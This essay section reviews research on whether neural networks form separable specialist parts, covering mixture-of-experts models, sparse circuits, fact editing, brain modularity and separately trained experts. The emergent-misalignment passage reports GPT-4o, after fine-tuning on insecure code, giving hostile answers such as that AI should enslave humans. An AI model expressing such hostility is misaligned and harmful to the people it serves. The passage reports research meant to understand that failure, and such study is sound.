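### Does a modular design produce specialists?

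In language, nobody knows the ideal division of labour, so it is hard to tell whether training has missed it. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, avoided this problem by inventing data with a known division. In the simplest version, each example contained two inputs and a label *c* that said which rule to apply:

*y* = *α*(*c*) *x*₁ + *β*(*c*) *x*₂

They used between 2 and 32 rules and gave the modular networks one module per rule. Altogether they trained about 20,000 models of four types:

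- a single large network
- a modular network that learned from the whole example how much to use each module
- a modular network that learned this from the rule label alone
- a modular network in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule

The networks with assigned modules usually did best, especially when there were many rules. Ordinary modular networks beat the single network only slightly. They left some modules unused while others handled several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. Showing the router only the rule label helped a little. So training didn't find the well-divided solution, even though one existed.

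This seems to conflict with the results from the Google translation models, where assigning experts in advance did worse than learning the assignment. The results probably differ because Mittal and colleagues had written the rules themselves and so knew how to divide the task, whereas nobody knew the right way to divide up translation. A developer who wants to assign experts to law and medicine doesn't know the right division either.

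Stronger walls between modules don't reliably help either. In toy networks, Béna and Goodman, in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that structural modularity guaranteed functional specialization only at extreme levels. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested larger models by rewarding separation during training. They divided the neurons in a layer into arbitrary clusters and measured

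*C* = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

They then trained the network to minimize

*L* = *L*(prediction) − *λC*

where *λ* sets the strength of the reward. In an ordinary image classifier, even the best division they found into two clusters gave a *C* of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance.

Rewarding the networks for separating into clusters made the clusters more separate, but not more specialized. In the image classifier, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, but clusters in a network trained without the reward specialized just as much. When the researchers fine-tuned Google's small language model Gemma on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialized by type of question with or without the reward, and accuracy was lower with it.

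The ordinary network needed, on average, 61 percent more parameters for each category than the separated image classifier. Using fewer parameters per category could make a network easier to study, even though the reward does not specify which abilities belong in which cluster.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) also reports that forced clustering lowers accuracy without giving modules meaningful roles. It instead proposes making groups of neurons compete for inputs, which resembles the competitive training of 1991.

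### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Researchers who study language models often look for circuits, small parts of a network that are enough to perform one task. How separate these circuits look depends on the size of the components they are made of. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of individual neurons were fairly specific. Deleting a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task more than deleting another task's circuit did, and the difference was about 30 percent of the original accuracy. Circuits made of larger components showed no such difference. However, the neuron circuits were much less consistent than the larger-component ones, which makes them a poor basis for a fixed boundary.

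Some parts of a network seem to serve every task. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, *Beyond Patching* (2026) identifies a set of units that all 12 tested tasks relied on. The more specialized units were mostly in the attention blocks of the last five layers.

Different circuits may do the same thing. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), it is better evidence of specialization if a circuit found on one kind of input fails on another. This test detected specialization in six small transformers that the researchers had trained to use two distinct mechanisms.

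Allowing fewer connections is one way to get cleaner circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A mixture of experts is sparse in a different sense, since few of its weights are zero.

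For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers deleted as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

One circuit closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. An early neuron detects both single and double quotation marks, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention block uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. The circuit has only nine connections, but its main components also have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even this circuit isn't isolated.

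Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a failure. The circuit that detects lists inside other lists averages a signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did make mistakes on long lists, as did similarly capable dense models. The researchers correctly predicted how the whole model would behave by studying one part, which comes closer to separate testing than anything in ordinary mixtures of experts.

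Most individual weights are still hard to explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model describe when each weight mattered, then tested the descriptions on new text. The descriptions were reliable for 15 percent of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6 percent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models.

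Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In the more complex circuits, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

### Finding a fact and changing it

If a model gives a wrong answer, one would expect the best place to correct it to be the place where the model stores the error. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing:

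1. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and recorded the probability of "Seattle", which was 92 percent.
2. They added noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", which cut the probability to 0.1 percent.
3. They ran the noisy prompt again but restored the original outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward blocks. The more the probability recovered, the more information about the fact those blocks were taken to carry.

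They then edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a different, false answer. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked best in the layers where restoring the outputs helped most. In layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, the correlation between edit success and how much restoring the outputs helped was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

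The running sum is a plausible explanation. An edited layer can add enough evidence for the new answer to outweigh the old one, wherever the old one came from. The original fact may then still be in the model. So when an edit removes an error, investigators can't conclude that the edited part caused the error.

Later work suggests localization can still be useful for some purposes. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn made a model fail on particular facts by switching off a few experts, though this worked in fewer than half of cases. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite a 2026 study by Orgad and colleagues in which the ability to generate harmful text depended on a compact set of weights that developers could delete. This set of weights resembles a module, but it covers a type of behaviour across many subjects.

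### Emergent misalignment

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can change its behaviour in others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect didn't appear when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, so the insecure code alone can't explain the change.

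Researchers at OpenAI proposed an explanation later that year. Using sparse autoencoders, they found features that corresponded to types of character, including a toxic one. Strengthening that feature in a normal model made its answers worse, and weakening it in a misaligned model made them better. On this account, training can most quickly make a model write bad code by strengthening a feature that many subjects share.

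*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that fits this. Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions. The harm was broad but uneven, and the model's activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards.

This affects whether a failure in one job spreads to others. If a hospital's software supplier fine-tunes a programming service on flawed code, a separate translation service works as before, even if both came from the same base model. If one model does both jobs, the same fine-tuning could also affect its advice to patients, and tests of its programming wouldn't reveal this. Tests on a few other subjects might miss it too, because the harm varies by subject.

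## What does specialization in the brain show about modular AI?

Dense networks often develop specialized neurons but rarely clean boundaries between them. The brain seems a more encouraging example, and supporters of modular AI often cite it. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) compares mixtures of experts to a brain whose specialized regions work together on complex tasks. *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) argues that AI agents should likewise have distinct cognitive modules, which developers could control more clearly and retrain one at a time.

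As an argument, the comparison has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain has regions that specialize in different functions.
2. Those regions are separable.
3. Together they form one general mind.
4. Artificial networks resemble the brain in this respect.
5. So a single AI model can be general and still have separable parts.

Good evidence supports the first premise, and few people would dispute the third. The second and fourth are much less certain, because a brain region can specialize without being separable, and evolution builds brains very differently from how developers train networks.

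### Fodor's modules

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor described mental modules by nine features. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), a system counts as a module if it has most of them to an appreciable degree:

- It deals with a narrow range of subject matter.
- It works automatically, whether or not the person wants it to.
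- The rest of the mind can't observe its intermediate steps.
- It is fast, usually taking half a second or less.
- It can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind.
- Its outputs are fairly simple, such as "dog" rather than "proton".
- It has its own fixed circuits in the brain.
- It breaks down in characteristic ways.
- It develops at a characteristic pace and in a characteristic order.

Fodor considered the fifth feature, informational encapsulation, more or less essential. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on one point inwards and those on the other point outwards. Measuring the lines doesn't remove the illusion, so the visual system apparently can't use what the person now knows. Encapsulation is close to Drexler's proposal to limit the information that each component receives.

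But Fodor thought that only perception and language were modular. He argued that the central systems, which form beliefs and make plans, can't be encapsulated because anything a person knows might be relevant. A doctor trying to explain a rash may need to know about drug reactions, the patient's holiday, or a change in the hospital's laundry detergent. People also judge a belief partly by how well it fits with everything else they believe, which no system could do with only a small store of information.

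Fodor thought this was a problem for science, which needs parts that researchers can isolate and that behave much the same in isolation as they do in place. Separate testing requires nearly the same thing. If he was right, the brain has separable parts for seeing and hearing but not for general reasoning, the ability that makes general AI models most useful.

Some critics doubt that even perception is encapsulated. The philosopher Jesse Prinz points to cases where one sense affects another or where context changes what people hear. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence later mentions an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange. Defenders of encapsulation reply that many such effects involve judgment, memory or attention rather than perception.

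### Massive modularity and its critics

Other theorists, such as Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers, think the whole mind is modular, including reasoning and planning. To make this plausible, Carruthers weakens the definition of a module so that it can use some outside information, but not all of it. *Modularity in cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) likewise defines modules by their specialized functions instead of by encapsulation.

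These weaker definitions may describe the mind better, but they are less useful to a safety engineer. Under Carruthers's definition, a translation module could read a patient's other records and still count as a module, as long as there was something it couldn't read.

The psychologist Michael Anderson argues that most brain regions of any size take part in tasks from several domains, which challenges the idea that functions have their own regions. The fusiform face area, which researchers once thought was reserved for faces, also responds to cars and birds. Broca's area, long associated with producing speech, also helps people recognize and order actions and imagine movements. On this view, mental functions depend on overlapping networks. This resembles the finding that most of the neurons important to one domain in a mixture of experts are important to others too.

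### The watchmakers

One of Carruthers's arguments for massive modularity is that evolution can only build something complex if it can change the parts separately. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, gave a well-known argument for a similar idea in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone rings, their unfinished assembly falls to pieces. Tempus assembles all 1,000 parts in one go. Hora makes stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch, so he needs 111 small assemblies.

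Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. To add *n* parts in a row without one, he will on average have to try adding a part this many times:

((1/0.99)*ⁿ* − 1) / 0.01

Completing an assembly takes about 10.6 tries for 10 parts and 2.3 million for 1,000. Hora completes 111 ten-part assemblies per watch, which takes roughly 1,200 tries, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. (Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000.) Simon concluded that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms.

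Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible, according to University of Colorado notes on *The Architecture of Complexity*. This definition would suit a safety engineer well, since AI services also interact.

However, evolution can't always change parts separately. It can't easily change the number of lungs, for example, without affecting other traits that depend on the body's symmetry. It also seems limited in how far it can change the size of one brain area alone.

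Simon's parable applies even less to training a neural network. Training adjusts all the parameters together, and if somebody interrupts it, the developer can save the half-trained network and resume later. Simon's argument therefore gives little reason to expect modules in a trained model, though it may help explain why engineers build large systems from finished components.

### Specialized regions and brain injuries

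The evidence for specialized regions is still strong. In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues described the fusiform face area, which responds much more to faces than to other objects. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes artificial networks fitted to brain responses from several visual areas. The network fitted to the face area was the best at telling faces apart. A region can respond much more strongly to one kind of input and still process others, so Kanwisher's findings are compatible with Anderson's.

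Language uses a larger network, mostly in the frontal and temporal areas of the left hemisphere. In *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) describe these areas as strongly interconnected, selective for language, and causally important for it. They respond to both speech and writing, but hardly at all to arithmetic or music. People with damage confined to these areas have severe trouble with language but can largely still do arithmetic, reason, and work out what others believe, as AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues note in *The LLM Language Network* (2025).

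Two other networks are involved in thinking. The theory of mind network is active when people reason about what others believe or intend. The multiple demand network becomes more active as tasks get harder, whether they involve words, numbers or space. These networks are evidence against the idea that reasoning has no specialized regions. But the multiple demand network also supports part of Fodor's view, because it is used for many kinds of thinking.

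Neuroscientists often infer separate systems from a double dissociation, in which one patient loses ability X but keeps Y, while another loses Y but keeps X. The second patient helps rule out the possibility that the first lost X only because it is harder than Y.

Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that either region is dedicated to one ability. Suppose region A does 70 percent of the work of reading and 30 percent of naming objects, region B does the reverse, and an ability fails when it loses more than half of its support. A patient with damage to A can name objects but can't read, while a patient with damage to B can read but can't name objects. The two patients show a perfect double dissociation, although both regions contribute to both abilities. Béna and Goodman also cite studies showing that inferences from damage to one area at a time, including double dissociations, can be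 misleading.

Abilities can also move to other parts of the brain. Some people who have an entire hemisphere removed early in life to treat severe epilepsy still develop close to normal cognitive abilities. So even if a region performs a particular function in a healthy adult, other tissue might have been able to take it on.

### Faces and objects in artificial networks

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained image networks to recognize faces, objects or both, to find out whether a network would develop a separate system for faces without being designed to. Networks trained on only one task did poorly on the other. Networks trained on both developed separate systems. The early stages of processing were shared, and the face-specific parts appeared towards the end, according to MIT News' *An optimized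 solution for face recognition*. Kanwisher, who worked on the study, concluded that the brain has a separate face system because "that is what an optimized solution looks like".

This supports the fourth premise, since nobody designed the division and the networks had no evolutionary history. But the amount of separation depended on the tasks. Networks trained on objects and either food or cars separated less than those trained on objects and faces, according to a talk abstract on World Wide, a site that lists scientific seminars. Law and medicine share vocabulary, facts and forms of argument, so they may resemble objects and cars more than objects and faces.

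Neural networks don't always develop separate parts for two tasks, even when the tasks are independent. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks that had to remember two unrelated signals. Their neurons responded to mixtures of both signals unless the training objective explicitly encouraged separation.

It is also risky to infer specialization from what neurons respond to. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* discusses evidence that face-selective units can appear in networks with random weights.

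### Language and reasoning in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues looked for a language network inside language models with a test that neuroscientists use on people. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, then found the units that responded more to the sentences than to the lists. A unit here is one number in the hidden state after a layer, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state has 131,072 units.

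Researchers switched off the most selective 1 percent of units in ten models. When given "The quick brown fox", the example models then wrote gibberish. Switching off a random 1 percent usually left the familiar ending, "jumps over the lazy dog", intact. Removing even the most selective 0.125 percent noticeably lowered scores on language tests.

The researchers also adapted tests for the multiple demand and theory of mind networks. Only three of the ten models showed the expected effect, in which removing certain units especially hurt performance on harder maths problems. Four had units that seemed specialized for reasoning about beliefs.

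A person with damaged language areas can still do arithmetic written in symbols, but AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a language model without its language units couldn't understand its input, so it couldn't perform any task given in words. The model's "language network" may include much of what it needs to function at all.

Larger models give clearer evidence of specialized reasoning. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six dense models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning (including maths and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then scored every neuron:

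score = (*a* − *a*′) × *g*

Here *a* and *a*′ are the neuron's activity on the two problems, and *g* estimates how much changing that activity would affect the model's preference for the right answer.

For each task, they selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons. Two tasks in the same area shared 12.9 percent of their selected neurons on average, and two tasks in different areas shared 3.0 percent. When the researchers replaced the activity of one task's neurons with their activity on the other version of the problem, accuracy on other tasks fell by these amounts:

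| Area of the task that supplied the neurons | Drop on other tasks in the same area | Drop on tasks in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is the best evidence so far that a general model can develop brain-like divisions without anyone designing them. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. That suggests the divisions reflect how capable models solve the problems, not just the words used in each area.

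The scoring method probably explains much of why the language neurons hardly mattered for reasoning, when removing the language units in the earlier study ruined everything. Suppose one neuron has an activity of 2 on the first problem and 0.5 on the second, and *g* is 0.4. Its score is 0.6. If another neuron has an activity of 5 on both, its score is zero, even if the model can't read either problem without it. The method finds neurons that distinguish one answer from another and misses those that both problems need equally. The earlier test compared sentences with nonsense, so it was more likely to find the units the model needs to read any sentence.

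Most of each ability also remained, since the largest average drop was about a third. The four areas are much broader than what a developer would normally want to remove. For example, a developer deleting knowledge of dangerous chemistry would want to keep formal reasoning. The match with the brain is partly assumed, because neuroscientists haven't tested many of the 46 tasks on people.

Han and colleagues suggest that these divisions reduce interference. A detective novel may require reasoning about both motives and bullet trajectories, and if these skills used the same neurons, training one could damage the other. Researchers also invented mixtures of experts in 1991 to reduce interference. Unlike Simon's argument, the argument from interference applies directly to trained networks. But it gives a reason for separation only where sharing does harm, and with subjects such as chemistry and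 medicine, learning one often helps with the other.

### Experts modelled on brain networks

Developers could build the brain's divisions into a model instead of waiting for them to appear. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) built MiCRo, a model with four experts per layer, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They started from small existing models and made four copies of every layer, including its attention block. A router sends each token to one of the four.

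They trained it in three stages:

1. They used 3,055 worked examples, in which another AI model had labelled each sentence with one of the four experts. Each expert learned from the sentences with its label.
2. They froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples.
3. They trained the whole model on about 939,000 ordinary examples without labels.

The specialization largely survived the third stage, even though that stage used about 300 times as many examples as the first. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced maths scores, while removing the social expert slightly improved them. The full model performed as well as or better than similar models trained without the brain-inspired labels. So a small amount of labelled data early in training can give experts roles that people recognize.

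MiCRo's experts are less separable than these results might suggest. Removing the language expert lowered scores on every test, much as removing language units did in ordinary models. The experts also aren't encapsulated, because a token can receive information from earlier tokens regardless of which experts processed them. The researchers haven't tried the method on models with more than 3 billion parameters. In nearly all large mixtures of experts, the experts share attention blocks, and when MiCRo's experts did so, the method didn't produce the same clear specialization at some model sizes.

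The brain also contributed less to MiCRo than its name implies. It supplied the four categories, but the labels and training produced the specialization. The researchers point out that the same method could use other categories, such as technical fields or human languages.

### When walls produce specialists

Béna and Goodman found that structural modularity guarantees specialization only at extreme levels. They used a network of two small modules, each of which received a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could recognize its own digit and send the other only a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

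The researchers varied the fraction *p* of possible connections between the modules that actually existed. For this design, a standard measure of structural modularity is

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*))

which is 0 when every connection exists and 0.5 when none does. With 11 percent of the connections, *Q* is already 0.40. In an earlier version of the work, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used modules of 100 neurons. On two of their three measures, specialization began to rise only when fewer than 1 percent of the connections remained. The later experiments used 25 neurons per module and again found only weak specialization at values of *Q* above 0.4.

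The later work also identified conditions that encourage specialization. The two digits had to vary independently, because if they were often the same, a module that recognized one could often predict the other. Scarce neurons or connections strengthened specialization, as did giving each module its own input. When both modules received both digits, they specialized mainly if each was too small to recognize both. Even then, a module's degree of specialization could change from moment to moment as the network processed its input.

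These are toy networks, but most of the conditions look unfavourable to specialization in mixtures of experts. All the experts in a layer read the same kind of hidden state, thousands of numbers pass from each layer to the next, and subjects overlap. Yet Han and colleagues found specialized neurons in dense models, so specialization doesn't require built-in divisions.

### Would a brain region qualify as a service?

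Even if an AI model had the same divisions as a brain, its parts would lack much of what a separate service offers. The table shows whether a typical specialized brain region has each of the seven properties of a service.

| Property | Does a brain region have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development | No | Regions grow and learn together, and nobody can train one without the others. |
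| Separate testing | No | Researchers study a region through its activity in a working brain or the effects of damage. |
| Limited capability | Partly | Language areas respond little to arithmetic, but the face area also responds to cars and birds. |
| Limited information | Partly | Some illusions persist when people know the truth, but context and other senses affect perception. |
| Clean removal | Partly | Damage can remove one ability and spare others, but other tissue may take over, especially in children. |
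| Independent failure | Partly | A local injury can leave distant regions working, but a seizure can spread from one region to others. |
| Clear responsibility | Partly | Doctors can often connect a lasting loss to an injury, but they can't trace an ordinary mistake to one region. |

A brain region comes closest to being a separate module when it can be lost without impairing the rest, and some patients with damaged language areas do keep most of their other abilities. But brain regions are not developed or tested separately, and both are central to Drexler's safety case. The brain is therefore evidence that a general system can contain specialists, but not that those specialists are separable in the stronger sense his case requires.

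Some of these failures come from biology and needn't apply to AI. Developers can do two things with a model that nobody can do with a human brain. They can copy it, remove a different part from each copy, and compare the results in an afternoon. They can also choose what a part learns from before it becomes entangled with the rest.

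## Can a model be trained so that parts of it work on their own?

A developer who wants a legal expert can train one on legal documents alone, but someone must then decide what counts as law and sort the training text. A training rule can instead cause experts to form groups by subject without anyone naming the subjects. Researchers have built models both ways. In both, an expert or group of experts works only together with the parts of the model that all the experts share.

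### Experts for labelled domains

In *DEMix Layers* (2021), Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues replaced every feed-forward block in a transformer with eight experts, one for each of eight sources of text, including US court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and product reviews. The model had no learned router. During training, each token went to the expert for its source, so every token of a court opinion went to the legal expert. The model didn't need load balancing because the researchers gave each expert the same amount of text.

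The labels helped small models most. With 125 million active parameters, perplexity averaged 18.4, compared with 19.9 for a dense model trained on the same balanced mixture. With 1.3 billion, the advantage disappeared: perplexity was 13.8, compared with 13.6 for the dense model. Blending several experts' predictions, weighted by how well each domain seemed to fit the text, lowered perplexity to 13.4. But a dense model did equally well when the researchers put a domain label at the start of each text.

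Gururangan and colleagues also proposed deleting an expert to restrict access to a domain, such as one that contains hate speech. They described this as simulating a model that had never trained on that domain. The resulting model still differs from one that never did, because it keeps attention blocks that learned from all eight sources.

### Joining separately trained models

In 2022, Margaret Li and colleagues went further with a method called Branch-Train-Merge. They made a complete copy of a model for each domain and trained the copies separately. For each prompt, the system picks the copies whose domains fit best and averages their predictions. This works much like a dispatcher between services, and the copies stay fully separable.

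Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, turned such copies into a single mixture of experts:

1. They made three copies of Meta's Llama 2 7B and trained one on maths, one on code and one on Wikipedia.
2. They placed the feed-forward blocks of the three copies and the original model side by side, as four experts per layer. They averaged the copies' attention blocks and other parameters.
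3. They added a router and trained the whole model on another 80 billion tokens drawn from all the data.

The separate copies improved in their specialties but got worse at some other tasks, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on maths raised the score on school maths problems from 14.7 to 39.5 percent but lowered the score on a trivia test from 58.5 to 37.1 percent. Keeping the original model as a fourth expert was meant to preserve its general knowledge.

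The third step undoes much of the separation. Somebody must have access to all the data, and any expert can learn from any of it during the joint training. If a developer had tested the maths copy before the merger, the results would no longer apply to the maths expert afterwards.

### How FlexOlmo avoids joint training

A hospital may be willing to contribute to a shared model but unable to hand over its patients' records. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture of experts designed for such cases at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. Each data owner trains an expert on its own computers and shares only the resulting parameters.

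Each data owner starts from the same public model, a dense network with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of web text. The owner copies each of the model's feed-forward blocks, so that every layer has two identical experts, then freezes the original expert and the attention blocks and trains only the copy and its part of the router on private data. Since every owner's expert is trained to work with the same frozen model, the experts should also work with one another. In a smaller test with four data sets, the merged model averaged 46.7 across the benchmarks, while a version without this coordination averaged 38.8.

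Ordinary routers learn from all the data at once, which would defeat the purpose. But a router is only a table of numbers with one row per expert, and owners can train the rows separately. An owner starts with a list of numbers that summarizes a sample of its documents, then adjusts that list while training the expert. To assemble the router, the developer stacks the rows. For a hidden state *x*, the score of expert *i* is

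score = *rᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*

where *rᵢ* is the expert's row and *bᵢ* is a negative number that Shi and colleagues call a bias. The public expert has a row but no bias. The bias is needed because each owner has only ever compared its expert with the public one. Suppose a word in an article about a football club's debts scores 2.6 for the news expert, 2.2 for the maths expert and 2.0 for the public expert. With a bias of −0.3 for each of the owners' experts, the scores become 2.3, 1.9 and 2.0. The maths expert, which had only narrowly beaten the public one, now ranks below it.

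The developer can also fine-tune the assembled router on public documents that resemble the owners' private ones. This raised the average in the four-set test from 46.7 to 47.8.

### FlexOlmo's scores

The full model combined the public expert with seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit. The data owners were imaginary, and the researchers assembled all seven data sets themselves. The model has 37 billion parameters and uses four of its eight experts, or 20 billion parameters, for each token. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for Branch-Train-Merge with the same data.

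Shi and colleagues compared only the four-set version with models trained jointly on all the data. The average below covers eight groups of tests.

| Model | MMLU | Maths | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 57.0 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Copy trained on maths | 51.1 | 50.4 | 18.1 | 42.5 |
| Copy trained on code | 30.0 | 6.0 | 22.4 | 27.5 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 59.6 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 43.4 |
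| FlexOlmo | 59.9 | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 57.8 | 49.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
| Joint training, same data, twice the computation | 63.1 | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

Joint training takes about twice as much computation for the same amount of text, so the table has two versions of it. Separate training did slightly better than the version with equal computation and 3.7 points worse than the version with equal data. Its weakest result was in programming, where it also fell behind the copy trained on code.

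### Withdrawing an expert

An owner who wants to leave asks the operator to delete its expert and the matching router rows from every layer. The rest of the model needs no further training. Deleting these parts removes the influence of the owner's data because no remaining parameter was trained on it. Pruning an ordinary mixture of experts cannot guarantee that. The optional router training is a small exception. It uses public documents chosen by a classifier that was trained on the private ones, so a faint trace of the private data could remain in the other router rows.

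When Shi and colleagues withdrew the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. But the public model scored 76.0 for news writing, as graded by another AI model, even though its training text excluded every news article a classifier could identify. The copy trained on news scored 77.7, and the full FlexOlmo scored 80.7. So most of the ability to write news didn't depend on the news expert. Withdrawal guarantees that a publisher's articles no longer affect the model, which is what a publisher might want in a copyright dispute. That isn't enough for a developer trying to remove a dangerous ability, because the public model or another owner's expert may also supply it.

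An expert can also leak some of its training data while it is in use. The researchers gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the maths set and checked whether any of ten attempts to continue each document nearly reproduced it. The public model did so for 0.1 percent of the documents, the copy trained on maths for 1.6 percent, and FlexOlmo with its maths expert for 0.7 percent. These rates are probably high for FlexOlmo's data sets, because the maths expert was trained on its documents three times. They would still be too high for patients' records. The researchers recommend that owners of sensitive data use differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much a model can reveal about any single record.

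### Fine-tuning the experts separately

FlexOlmo covers only pretraining. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to later training stages, in which models learn to follow instructions, call software tools and refuse harmful requests. They used a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model as a frozen expert and added separately trained experts for maths, code, tool use and safety.

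Freezing everything outside the experts no longer worked. A tool-use expert trained that way scored 20.3, hardly better than the 19.6 of a model without tool training, because calling a tool requires special tokens that the frozen embeddings and output layer had not been trained on. Unfreezing those two parts raised the score to 46.4. For reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check, the researchers had to unfreeze the attention blocks as well. When they merged the experts, they averaged the different versions of the shared parts.

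The merged model averaged 49.1 across seven test categories. Retraining a dense model on everything, including the large-scale domain text, gave 50.5, while retraining only the later stages gave 47.8. The separate experts were also easy to upgrade. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the programming score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed no other category's score by more than two points, though the researchers also retrained the router. A hospital that replaced its translation service would hope for a similar result, but it would not have to retest its other services.

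These gains come with some loss of FlexOlmo's separability. Because the shared parts average what several experts learned, deleting one expert doesn't remove what its training contributed to them. The experts also depend heavily on running together. Reducing the number active for each token from four of the five to three lowered the model's average score from 48.2 to 36.8 and its maths score from 55.1 to 19.5.

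The experts also aren't narrow, because an expert that knew only its own subject would make a poor assistant. When Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned the maths expert on maths examples alone, its average over all categories was 25.8, so they mixed in general examples, which raised it to 36.8. Adding a safety expert raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0, but an operator could presumably undo most of that gain by deleting the expert.

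Size is another difficulty, because every FlexOlmo expert has as many feed-forward parameters as a complete model. A Danish group that wants hospitals, universities and public bodies to contribute experts found that the combined model would grow too large for their computers. Its design, *FlexMoRE* (2026), keeps one full-size public expert and replaces most of the others with low-rank adapters, which store a change to a large table of numbers as the product of two thin ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has about 16.8 million numbers, while two 4,096 by 16 tables have about 131,000 in total. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the best version used less than a third of the parameters of full-size experts and outperformed them. Experts for reasoning needed larger adapters than experts for factual knowledge.

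### Letting each document choose a pool

All these methods require people to define the domains. Labeling trillions of tokens is expensive, and the labels are often ambiguous. When a request falls outside the chosen domains, it isn't clear which expert should handle it.

*ModuleFormer* (2023) was an early attempt to do without labels. It divided both the attention and feed-forward blocks into experts, and its training objective rewarded a strong statistical link between tokens and the experts that process them. The original tests compared it only with dense models. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tried to reproduce it. Their version did no better than an ordinary mixture of experts, and it deteriorated badly when they kept fewer than 40 percent of its experts.

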